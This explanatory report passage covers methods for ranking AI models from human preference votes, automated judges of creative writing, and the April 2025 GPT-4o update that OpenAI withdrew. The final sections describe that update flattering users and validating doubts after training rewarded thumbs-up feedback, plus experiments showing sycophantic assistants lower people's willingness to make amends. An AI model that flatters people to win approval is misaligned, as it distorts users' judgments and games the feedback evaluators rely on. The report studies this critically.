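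This method avoids the three problems with rankings. When there is a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several models. If one model beats every other, it gets all the probability. Adding an exact copy of a model splits that model's probability between the two and doesn't change the other models' shares. This guarantee assumes the copy has the same margins as the original, so a copy that does better by chance in a small number of votes could still change the result.

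### English and Spanish speakers

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. Every margin is 0.6. The combined margins depend on the share of users who speak English:

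| Margin | English speakers | Spanish speakers | 60% English | 40% English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 over model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 over model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 1 over model 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

With 60% English speakers, the last margin is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. Model 1 beats both other models, so the maximal lottery assigns it probability 1.

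With 40% English speakers, that margin becomes −0.12 and the combined preferences form a cycle. In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Models 1, 2 and 3 therefore get probabilities in the ratio 0.6 : 0.12 : 0.6, or about 0.45, 0.09 and 0.45. The lottery's average margin against model 1 is 0.09 × (−0.6) + 0.45 × 0.12 = 0. It is also zero against models 2 and 3, so no model has an advantage over the lottery.

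This lottery is very sensitive to small changes in who votes. With 51% English speakers, model 1 gets all the probability. With 49%, models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each, although model 2 still beats model 3 by 80 to 20. A Bradley-Terry ranking would put the models in the order 1, 2, 3 in both cases. This ranking is steadier, but at 49% it doesn't show that a slim majority prefers model 3 to model 1.

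The combined lottery can also serve one group badly. When English speakers make up 60% of the population, everybody gets model 1, but Spanish speakers would choose model 3 over it 80% of the time.

### Maximizing the worst result

A robust lottery maximizes the lowest win rate that any group gives it against any fixed rival. The guarantee can never exceed 50%, because the rival could be the same mixture of models. In the English and Spanish example, the best choice is two thirds on model 1 and one third on model 2, with a guaranteed win rate of 40%:

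| Probability of models 1, 2 and 3 | Worst result among English speakers | Worst result among Spanish speakers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.45, 0.09, 0.45 | 34% | 39% | 34% |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

To see why nothing does better, let a be the probability of model 1, and consider two of the possible matchups. When English speakers compare the lottery with model 1, a draw of model 1 counts as an even match and any other draw wins only 20% of the time:

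0.5a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.3a

When Spanish speakers compare the lottery with model 3, model 1 wins 20% of the time and model 2 wins 80%. The lottery does best by giving all the remaining probability to model 2:

0.2a + 0.8(1 − a) = 0.8 − 0.6a

The first result rises with a and the second falls. They are equal when 0.9a = 0.6, so a = 2/3 and both are 40%. Any other value of a would push one of them below 40%. The lottery does at least as well in the remaining matchups, winning 70% of the time against model 2 in both groups, 80% against model 3 among English speakers, and 40% against model 1 among Spanish speakers.

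Evaluators can also choose a rule between the ordinary maximal lottery and the full worst-case rule. Khalaf and colleagues set this with a parameter, ρ (rho), the largest share of users that the evaluator thinks might move between groups. At ρ = 0, the evaluator trusts the current shares and gets the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1, the evaluator prepares for any mix of groups, including one in which everyone belongs to the worst-served group.

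Suppose the current share of English speakers is 60% and ρ is 0.2, so the share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The robust lottery then chooses model 1 with a probability of about 91% and model 2 with a probability of about 9%. It guarantees 47%, compared with 44% for model 1 alone. In this example, English speakers therefore give up very little for a small amount of protection.

### Tests on Arena and HUMAINE votes

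Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on Arena votes from April to July 2025. They grouped the votes by prompt language, the only information about voters in the dataset, and kept 23 models and four languages. English accounted for 26,172 of the 37,109 votes, Polish for 4,842, Russian for 3,530 and Chinese for 2,565.

The ordinary maximal lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means that no other model beat it in the combined votes and there was no cycle at the top. The full worst-case rule spread the probability across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This spread therefore came from differences between the language groups.

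The researchers then calculated lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this 200 times. As they raised ρ, the win rate rose in the worst-served group and fell slightly in the best-served groups. The robust lotteries also gave more reliable estimates. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on the new votes than on the votes used to calculate it, compared with a drop of about 2 points at ρ = 1.

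The method also raised the win rates of the worst-served groups on HUMAINE's votes, and again modestly lowered those of the best-served. Khalaf and colleagues used 15 models and grouped participants by ethnicity. They also tried political affiliation, but not age. Age would probably have been a harder test, since HUMAINE's own rankings varied about twice as much by age as by ethnicity.

Small groups cast few votes on each pair of models. Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, so the Chinese-language votes average about ten per pair, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 16 percentage points. On the pair where languages disagreed most, English-language votes favored Claude Opus 4 and the other three languages favored Gemini 2.0 Flash, but that pair had only 5 Chinese-language votes, 10 Russian and 17 Polish. If voters in all four languages were evenly divided between two models, English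 would still differ from the other three about one time in eight by chance. Such a split is more likely still in the pairs the researchers picked out, because they chose the ones with the most disagreement.

The improvement on new votes is good evidence that the differences between groups are not all noise, but weaker evidence that these four models are the right ones. When Khalaf and colleagues repeated the calculation on resampled votes, some of the probability also went to OpenAI's o3, which was not one of the four.

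### One buyer, one model

Most buyers want one model, and a lottery doesn't identify which one to choose. In the English and Spanish example, each model on its own has a guarantee of only 20%, so the worst-case rule gives a buyer no reason to prefer one over another. The lottery's 40% guarantee applies before the draw, so an English speaker can still end up with model 2, which English speakers rank below model 1 by 80 to 20.

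Khalaf and colleagues accept that their method does not produce a leaderboard. They present the result as a set of models that complement one another, which suits a service that can offer several. A buyer can also add limits on price, speed or performance on another test. Price matters because it differs widely between models; the researchers list Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro at $1.25.

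For those who need a full ranking, they point to the method of Lanctot and colleagues. It finds the maximal lottery, puts every model the lottery might pick on the top level, then repeats the process with the remaining models. Lanctot and colleagues tried it on AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds of task. The top six levels each had one model, and the seventh had two. In the example with 40% English speakers, though, all three models would share the top level, so the buyer would still have to choose.

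A service that knows each user's language can do better than a robust lottery. It could give English speakers model 1 and give each Spanish speaker one of the three models at random. Both groups would then have a guarantee of 50%, compared with 40% when everyone shares the same lottery. The robust lottery is most useful when the service can't tell which group a user belongs to, or has to treat everyone alike.

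Some people may also object to leaving the choice to chance. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig quote a warning that "public opinion must first be consulted, and perhaps educated" before anyone uses maximal lotteries in practice. That concern is more serious for electing a government than for choosing a chatbot, since Arena already assigns models to visitors at random.

### Choosing the groups and their weight

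The result also depends on which groups the evaluator decides to protect. If nobody had recorded language in the example with 60% English speakers, the evaluator would have chosen model 1 and never learned that Spanish speakers strongly preferred model 3. Dividing users into more groups protects more of them, but each group has fewer votes and is more likely to look unusual by chance. Adding groups also never raises the guarantee and may lower it.

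Khalaf and colleagues' definition works with any set of groups but gives no rule for choosing them. They formed groups from the information in the datasets, which may not include the most important division. For comforting messages, that division might be between people who want sympathy and people who want advice, and either kind can write in English or Polish. Demographic groups also predict individual choices poorly, so a lottery that protects every age group may still leave many individuals with a reply they dislike.

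The worst-case rule can also give a small group a lot of influence. In the example, the robust lottery is the same whether Spanish speakers make up 40% of users or 1%. If they make up 1%, the guaranteed win rate falls from 50% to 40% for the other 99% of users so that it can rise from 20% to 40% for Spanish speakers. Some people would consider that fair, while others would think the majority loses too much.

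The researchers' answer is to choose a smaller ρ. They also give a formula for setting ρ from the data when the only concern is that the sample may misrepresent the groups' true shares. For the four language groups on Arena, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.025 at 95% confidence. Sampling error therefore justifies only a slight departure from the ordinary lottery. A value near 1 needs a different reason, such as a commitment to treating the groups equally.

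An intermediate value of ρ could make sense if the mix of people using a model is expected to change. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose by about 20 percentage points in less than two years, and a ρ of 0.2 would cover another shift of that size.

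## Automated judges on two benchmarks of taste

Rankings and lotteries both need thousands of human votes, so developers often use reward models or model judges instead. Two benchmarks test how well these tools match people's taste in writing. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, which contains pairs of texts that trained raters saw a clear difference between. Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues' collection of open-ended requests, keeps cases where raters disagree.

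### How WritingPreferenceBench removes disagreement

Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, including poems, fantasy stories, eulogies and marketing emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and the instructors revised them until both approved. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cabinet. Twenty language models then wrote five texts for each prompt.

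An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven people rated the rest, four of them in English and seven in Chinese. They had eight hours of training, in which they practiced on 50 examples and discussed their disagreements. They used a four-point scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Creative and stylish enough to publish |
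| 2 | Well structured but predictable |
| 1 | Formulaic, or with significant flaws |
| 0 | Incoherent or irrelevant |

A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three raters preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much. The two-rater rule removes few pairs, because at least two raters must agree whenever all three have a favorite. The one-point gap is stricter. If it applies to average scores, it excludes a pair when two raters score text A one point higher and the third scores text B one point higher, since A's average is then only a third of a point higher.

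The result is 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The answer key records which text in each pair a small trained panel found clearly more creative. The English panel had only four raters and each text got three scores, so each rater probably scored about three quarters of the texts. Training also taught the raters a common standard, so their agreement is weaker evidence that other readers share their taste.

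Ying and colleagues wanted the benchmark to measure taste alone, independent of errors and length, but they only partly succeeded. Under their full instructions, a text could get a 1 for being in the wrong language, and rejected English texts scored 1.6 on average. The chosen English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts explain much of that difference, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. Always picking the longer text might therefore do better than chance, but the study doesn't report how that rule would score.

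### How Infinity-Chat keeps it

For the human ratings in Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues chose 50 prompts. They sorted the models' replies to each prompt into 15 groups of similar replies and took one from each group, so that raters would see a variety. Twenty-five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs per prompt. In each comparison, they could rate either reply as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as similar.

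The 2,296 raters all spoke English as their first language, and about 85% came from the US, the UK or Canada. They weren't trained to agree, and their instructions were to follow their intuition if they were unsure.

Suppose a prompt asks for a eulogy, and one version is plain while the other is full of striking images. If 15 raters prefer the plain version and 10 prefer the other, Infinity-Chat records all 25 votes, while WritingPreferenceBench would probably leave the pair out. A judge's score on WritingPreferenceBench therefore doesn't measure how it handles a eulogy that divides readers. An evaluator using Infinity-Chat has the votes but must still decide what a good judge would do with them.

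Jiang and colleagues measure how divided the votes are with Shannon entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of raters who chose each option. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same option, and about 2.32 if the 25 votes divide evenly among all five. Most pairs in Infinity-Chat had entropy toward the high end of this range.

Entropy can be high even when every rater prefers the same reply. If 13 raters call reply A much better and 12 call it slightly better, the entropy is almost exactly 1, the same as if 13 had called A much better and 12 had called B much better. Jiang and colleagues also calculated a version that merges "much" and "slightly", which avoids this problem. Neither version separates taste from carelessness, because doing so requires repeat ratings.

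Recording how votes split takes many votes per pair, which leaves fewer pairs covered. The 12,500 comparisons cover only 500 pairs, but would have covered more than 4,000 with three votes per pair.

### Scores on WritingPreferenceBench

Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 model judges. Four of the reward models are scalar, the ordinary kind that returns only a number. The other three write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The table shows how often each chose the text that the raters preferred:

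| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Scalar reward models** | | |
| AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| **Reasoning reward models** | | |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| **Average of 14 model judges** | 55.5% | 52.0% |

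The abstract reports 52.7% for scalar reward models, 53.9% for model judges and 81.8% for reasoning reward models. The first two figures are averages, but 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The other five reasoning results range from 50.3% to 73.3%, and the average of all six is 64.6%. Comparing averages, the reasoning models lead the scalar ones by about 12 points rather than 29.

Reasoning also may not have produced the lead. Two of the reasoning models, each with 7 billion parameters, scored 25 points apart in English and 23 in Chinese. Among the 14 judges, reasoning made no consistent difference. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without a separate reasoning stage, had the best score at 68.7%. The best reward model's training probably matters more than its reasoning.

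The scalar models' average, which Ying and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance, is misleading about individual models. RM-Mistral's 62.6% is far above chance, since coin tosses would score between 47% and 53% on 1,200 pairs about 95% of the time. AceMath, one of the models that lower the average, is a reward model for mathematics that few developers would choose to judge poems.

Some judges scored worse than random guessing. On the 600 Chinese pairs, where guessing would usually score between 46% and 54%, o3 scored 42.0%, which suggests that it favored something the raters disliked. The pattern is stronger for English scripts, where the 14 judges averaged 32% and only one scored above 50%. The judges may share a taste that the raters don't, or the result may be peculiar to a small set of scripts.

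Some of these sets are very small. Scores for Chinese poetry are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs. AceMath's 18.2% there, the lowest reward model score in the study, would be 2 correct answers out of 11, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. Skywork-Gemma's 81.8% on the same poems would be 9 out of 11. Ying and colleagues cite such swings as evidence that reward models are unstable across genres, but with so many models and genres, chance alone would produce a few results like these. They also report at least 20 pairs per category in each language, which would require at least 1,020 Chinese pairs across the 51 categories, but there are only 600.

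AceMath and Skywork-Gemma differ in size and maker, yet their English scores match to one decimal place in seven of the eight genres and are 48.0% and 49.0% in the other. The most likely explanation is a copying error. Leaving out either row would raise the scalar average only from 52.7% to 53.5%. Such an error would matter more for the claim that a 27-billion-parameter model does no better than a smaller one, because Skywork-Gemma is the only reward model of that size.

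Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors. They point out that such models reach 95% on RewardBench, a benchmark where one reply is often wrong or unsafe. But RewardBench and WritingPreferenceBench also differ in subject, length and language. A more direct test would add errors to the rejected texts in WritingPreferenceBench and check whether the same models then ranked the pairs accurately.

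The scores also don't show that scalar models cannot learn these raters' taste, since nobody trained them on it. All the models had to predict what four English speakers or seven Chinese speakers would consider creative. The judges date from 2025 and newer ones may predict this better, although a model judge in the November 2026 study of short stories still failed to capture the differences between readers.

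### Upvotes as an answer key

Training on the target audience's choices seems to help. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses upvotes as the answer key for stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. It has 2,480 test pairs and 43,827 training pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the upvotes 73% of the time. The best reward models trained on the dataset, including a scalar one with 8 billion parameters, reached 78%.

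An upvote is not a rating, nor does it compare two stories, because the voter may have read only one of them. Upvote counts also depend on how many people saw each story. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvote counts differed by at least 25%. They also required the winner to be the newer story, so that it could not have won by being online longer. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

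This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about dates leveled off at 65%, and one trained on about a million pairs without the length correction leveled off at 70%. Both did worse than the same model trained on the 43,827 cleaned pairs. Part of the advantage comes from the test itself, which balances length, so a model that favors long stories must do badly on it.

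When Fein and colleagues trained reward models to write an explanation before choosing, the models' accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. The explanations they were trained on came from GPT-4.1, so the models may have learned to imitate its arguments instead of learning the readers' taste. This result and the mixed results on WritingPreferenceBench make it hard to believe that judging taste requires reasoning.

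Upvotes measure popularity with one forum's readers, who often rewarded surprising twists and jokes, according to Fein and colleagues. The researchers also had their best reward model rank AI-written stories for each prompt. People generally preferred the top-ranked story to the bottom-ranked one, but that is a much easier choice than one between two good stories.

### Correlations with the average of 25 raters

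Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating of each of the 750 replies with three kinds of automatic score. They used six reward models and four judges, which were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, each with two rubrics. They also calculated perplexity under 56 language models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the words of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word or word fragment)

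A predictable text has low perplexity, so low perplexity counted as a high score. The average rank correlations with human ratings were 0.36 for perplexity, 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for judges. Perplexity measures predictability, yet it did at least as well as tools built to assess quality. Length may be part of the reason, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity and people often prefer longer replies.

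The tools did worse on comparisons, where the researchers correlated the difference between two replies' automatic scores with the average human preference. Perplexity reached a correlation of about 0.41, but the reward models averaged 0.20 and the judges averaged less.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at replies of similar quality and found lower correlations. They conclude that reward models and judges are poorly calibrated for such replies. But correlations usually fall when the range of quality narrows, even if a judge is no worse than before. Height predicts success at basketball quite well in the general population, and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If selection reduces the standard deviation of human ratings to a fraction u of its original size, an original correlation r becomes approximately

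r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

One of the researchers' methods pools replies to all prompts and keeps the group whose average ratings are closest together. If ratings follow a bell curve, the middle 80% have a standard deviation 0.66 times the original, the middle 60% have 0.46, and the middle 40% have 0.30. The table compares the correlations that this narrowing alone would produce with those in the study:

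| Replies kept | Perplexity: expected / found | Reward models: expected / found | Judges: expected / found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.14 |
| 40% | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.12 |

The expected figures are rough, because real ratings don't follow a perfect bell curve and the formula is for ordinary rather than rank correlation. Still, the narrower range of ratings explains most of the fall in correlation. The low correlations mean that a developer choosing between two good replies gets little help from a judge, but they don't show that judges are especially weak on good replies.

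When Jiang and colleagues instead selected the most similar replies within each prompt, perplexity's correlation stayed between 0.34 and 0.43, and the reward models' between 0.28 and 0.33. Quality still differed between prompts, so this method probably narrowed the range of quality less. The judges' correlation still fell from 0.31 to between 0.21 and 0.27, which is the better evidence that they struggle to rank similar replies to the same prompt.

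The results for replies that divided raters depend heavily on which of six measures of division the researchers used. On the 120 most divided replies, the reward models' correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 and the judges' was between 0.25 and 0.34, both close to the figures for all replies. Only perplexity's correlation clearly fell, to between 0.06 and 0.29. On the 30 most divided replies, the reward models' correlation was −0.07 with one measure and 0.38 with another. A correlation based on 30 items has a margin of error of almost 0.4, so these figures are weak evidence.

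Some of the drop in correlation also comes from selecting the most divided replies. A reply with ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 must average 3, so the most divided replies tend to have similar averages. The effect is stronger for comparisons, where an even split between two replies means an average preference of zero. With the overall-quality rubric, GPT-4o's correlation dropped from 0.24 on all 500 pairs to 0.03 on the 325 most divided, where there was less of a collective preference to predict.

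Jiang and colleagues are most concerned that reward models give very different scores to replies that people like equally. Correlation can't detect this fault either, because multiplying every score by ten would make the gaps ten times larger without changing the correlation. The study of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref detected it by measuring the gaps directly.

### Similar replies from different models

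A judge that always favors one kind of reply could push models toward that kind of reply, because developers train models to earn high scores. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and found that models already give similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly answered that time is a river, and less often that it is a weaver.

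To measure this, the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with identical lists scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The 50 most similar replies to a prompt came from about eight models on average.

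More random sampling helped only a little. With settings designed to increase variety, 61% of reply pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The study did not ask 50 people for a metaphor as a comparison, so it is hard to say how repetitive this is by human standards. Two replies to the same prompt also share a subject, which raises their similarity even if the ideas differ.

Reward models that learn a single consensus could cause some of this convergence. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the river and 45% prefer a less familiar metaphor. A reward model trained on majority labels would learn to score the river higher, and a chatbot trained to maximize that score would choose the river every time. If several companies collected similar votes, their chatbots could converge on the same answer.

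The study does not test this hypothesis. People also often write about time as a river, so models could have learned the metaphor before any reward model scored them. Other possible causes include shared training data and training on one another's output. Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and propose comparing chatbots with models that have not yet learned to follow instructions. If those models gave much more varied answers, the later training would be the more likely cause.

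Repetition may also affect the two answer keys differently. WritingPreferenceBench's trained raters read many AI-written texts and had instructions to mark down predictable ones. An Infinity-Chat rater who saw the river metaphor only once had less reason to find it stale. A judge could therefore match one group's taste but not the other's.

### Judges that predict the spread of votes

Li and colleagues tested their idea by training small language models as judges that predict what share of people would prefer reply B to reply A, instead of picking a winner.

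They tried two kinds of training with the same number of votes. In one, the model saw 5,000 pairs with ten votes each and learned to write the average. In the other, it saw 50,000 pairs with one vote each and earned a reward after every report. For a reported share q and a vote y, which is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise, the reward was

1 − (q − y)²

This is the squared-error scoring from the 60/40 example, in which an honest report did best. The same holds for any true share p, because the average penalty is

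p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The judge cannot change the last term, so it does best by setting q equal to p. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes more. A judge that assigns a 99% chance of winning to the reply a voter rejects loses 0.98 points under the squared rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic one. The squared rule worked better, perhaps because such large penalties made training unstable.

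The table shows results for Google's Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each. Temperature scaling is a fix that takes less compute. It uses a single factor to raise or lower the confidence of all of a model's predictions.

| Method | Mean squared error in the share | Matches the majority | Same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a percentage | 0.126 | 78% | 73% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 81% | 80% |
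| Training on ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 83% | 84% |
| Training on single votes, squared rule | 0.076 | 87% | 89% |

The model learned more from single votes on many pairs than from ten votes on fewer pairs. The test still used ten votes per pair to estimate the share, so this result doesn't show that a benchmark needs only one. Training also made the model's choices depend less on the order of the replies. After training, Qwen-2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, picked the same winner in both orders for 90% of pairs, up from 50%.

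The predictions were still imprecise. A mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points, compared with 29 for temperature scaling. Part of this error, at most 0.025 of the 0.076, comes from estimating the true share from ten votes. Temperature scaling was slightly better on calibration error, which measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

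A more serious limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people, cast all the votes in the table. Li and colleagues used the model, playing randomly chosen personas, because most datasets have too few human votes per pair. The trained judges therefore predict the votes of one model imitating people. Those simulated voters might disagree about different replies than real people do, or agree too often.

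The researchers tested the judges on about 1,000 items that three human experts labeled. The Gemma judge matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, which was already an old model. But the test scored only the judge's choice of winner, so it can't show whether the judge could identify items on which people were divided. On JudgeBench, which has verifiable answers in subjects such as maths and coding, the same judge scored 47%. Li and colleagues say that training did not harm its performance on such tasks, but they don't report a score for Gemma before training.

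Infinity-Chat's comparisons would allow a better test. A judge could predict each reply's share of the votes, with "similar" counting as half a vote for each reply, and the evaluator could measure the error. With 25 votes per pair, the estimated share for an evenly divided pair has a standard error of at most 10 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal errors of the size Li and colleagues found. The 500 pairs come from only 50 prompts, so they would be more useful for testing a judge than for training one.

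## The GPT-4o update that users approved and OpenAI withdrew

A model judge that predicted people's votes perfectly could still mislead a developer if people vote for replies that do them no good. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the update in tests liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy and useful criticism.

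### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. For the April update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

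A new signal can change which reply the training favors, even if the other signals stay the same. Suppose the existing signals give an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the total scores are

honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. A developer who raised w from 0.3 to 0.5 would start rewarding flattery, even though users liked flattery no more than before. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it believes its changes similarly weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

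The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may have contributed in combination. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

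Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their behavior with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users preferred the replies of the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the A/B test was not an independent check, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the model had just been trained to get favorable feedback of this kind.

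Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each new model, and some said this one felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to set against the A/B results. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

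| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update. |
| Friday, April 25 | The release reached all users. |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late at night to reduce the problem. |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI published its detailed account and new launch rules. |

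### Whose judgment prevailed

Many users complained as soon as the update came out. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". People who complain are not a random sample of users, and OpenAI has not published the approval rates from before or after the launch, so most users may still have liked the update when OpenAI withdrew it.

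OpenAI justified the withdrawal by saying that the update had validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that interpreting user feedback was ultimately its own responsibility. It also cited its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. It did not claim that most users had changed their minds. OpenAI therefore overruled the users in the A/B test on the basis of a policy it had written itself. The policy predated the update, so OpenAI had not invented it to suit the complaints, but OpenAI had no test to enforce it, and the policy did not prevent the launch.

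OpenAI also didn't apply the policy strictly afterward. It restored a version from late March, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI had overridden a warning from testers, but under its new launch rules, testers' impressions of problems with personality, deception or reliability can block a launch even if the A/B results are good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

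OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. This improvement is unsurprising, since the model was trained to lower this kind of score. Early results from real conversations are better evidence. They showed sycophancy falling by 69% in conversations with free users and 75% in those with paying users. These figures don't show whether people got better advice, because a model could also avoid flattery by being needlessly critical.

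### Experiments on approval and benefit

OpenAI did not measure whether people who used the April update were worse off. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable assistants to test whether agreeableness leaves users worse off.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments about conflicts between people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from a Reddit forum, whose users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either supported the person or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how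 the supportive assistant's users differed from the other group:

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief in having been right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |

In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment with similar results, and the quality ratings were 9–15% higher across all three. They also analyzed participants' letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of the participants who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

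The 9% advantage in quality is modest. In the live conversations it was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the critical assistant still scored about 5. But the higher-rated replies made people less willing to repair a relationship, and a benchmark based on these ratings would rank the assistant that gave them above the critical one.

Whether the supportive assistant did harm depends on who was right in the conflict. For the imagined conflicts, the researchers used the forum's verdict, which is a judgment by strangers. The live experiment had no verdict. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and if the critical assistant persuaded them to apologize anyway, that was not a benefit. Cheng and colleagues also did not test a neutral assistant, so support may have made people more confident, criticism may have made them less confident, or both.

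*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, people who talked to the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one did, and were no less willing to consider the other person's perspective. The measures differ from those Cheng and colleagues used, but the result suggests that part of the earlier effect came from the critical assistant.

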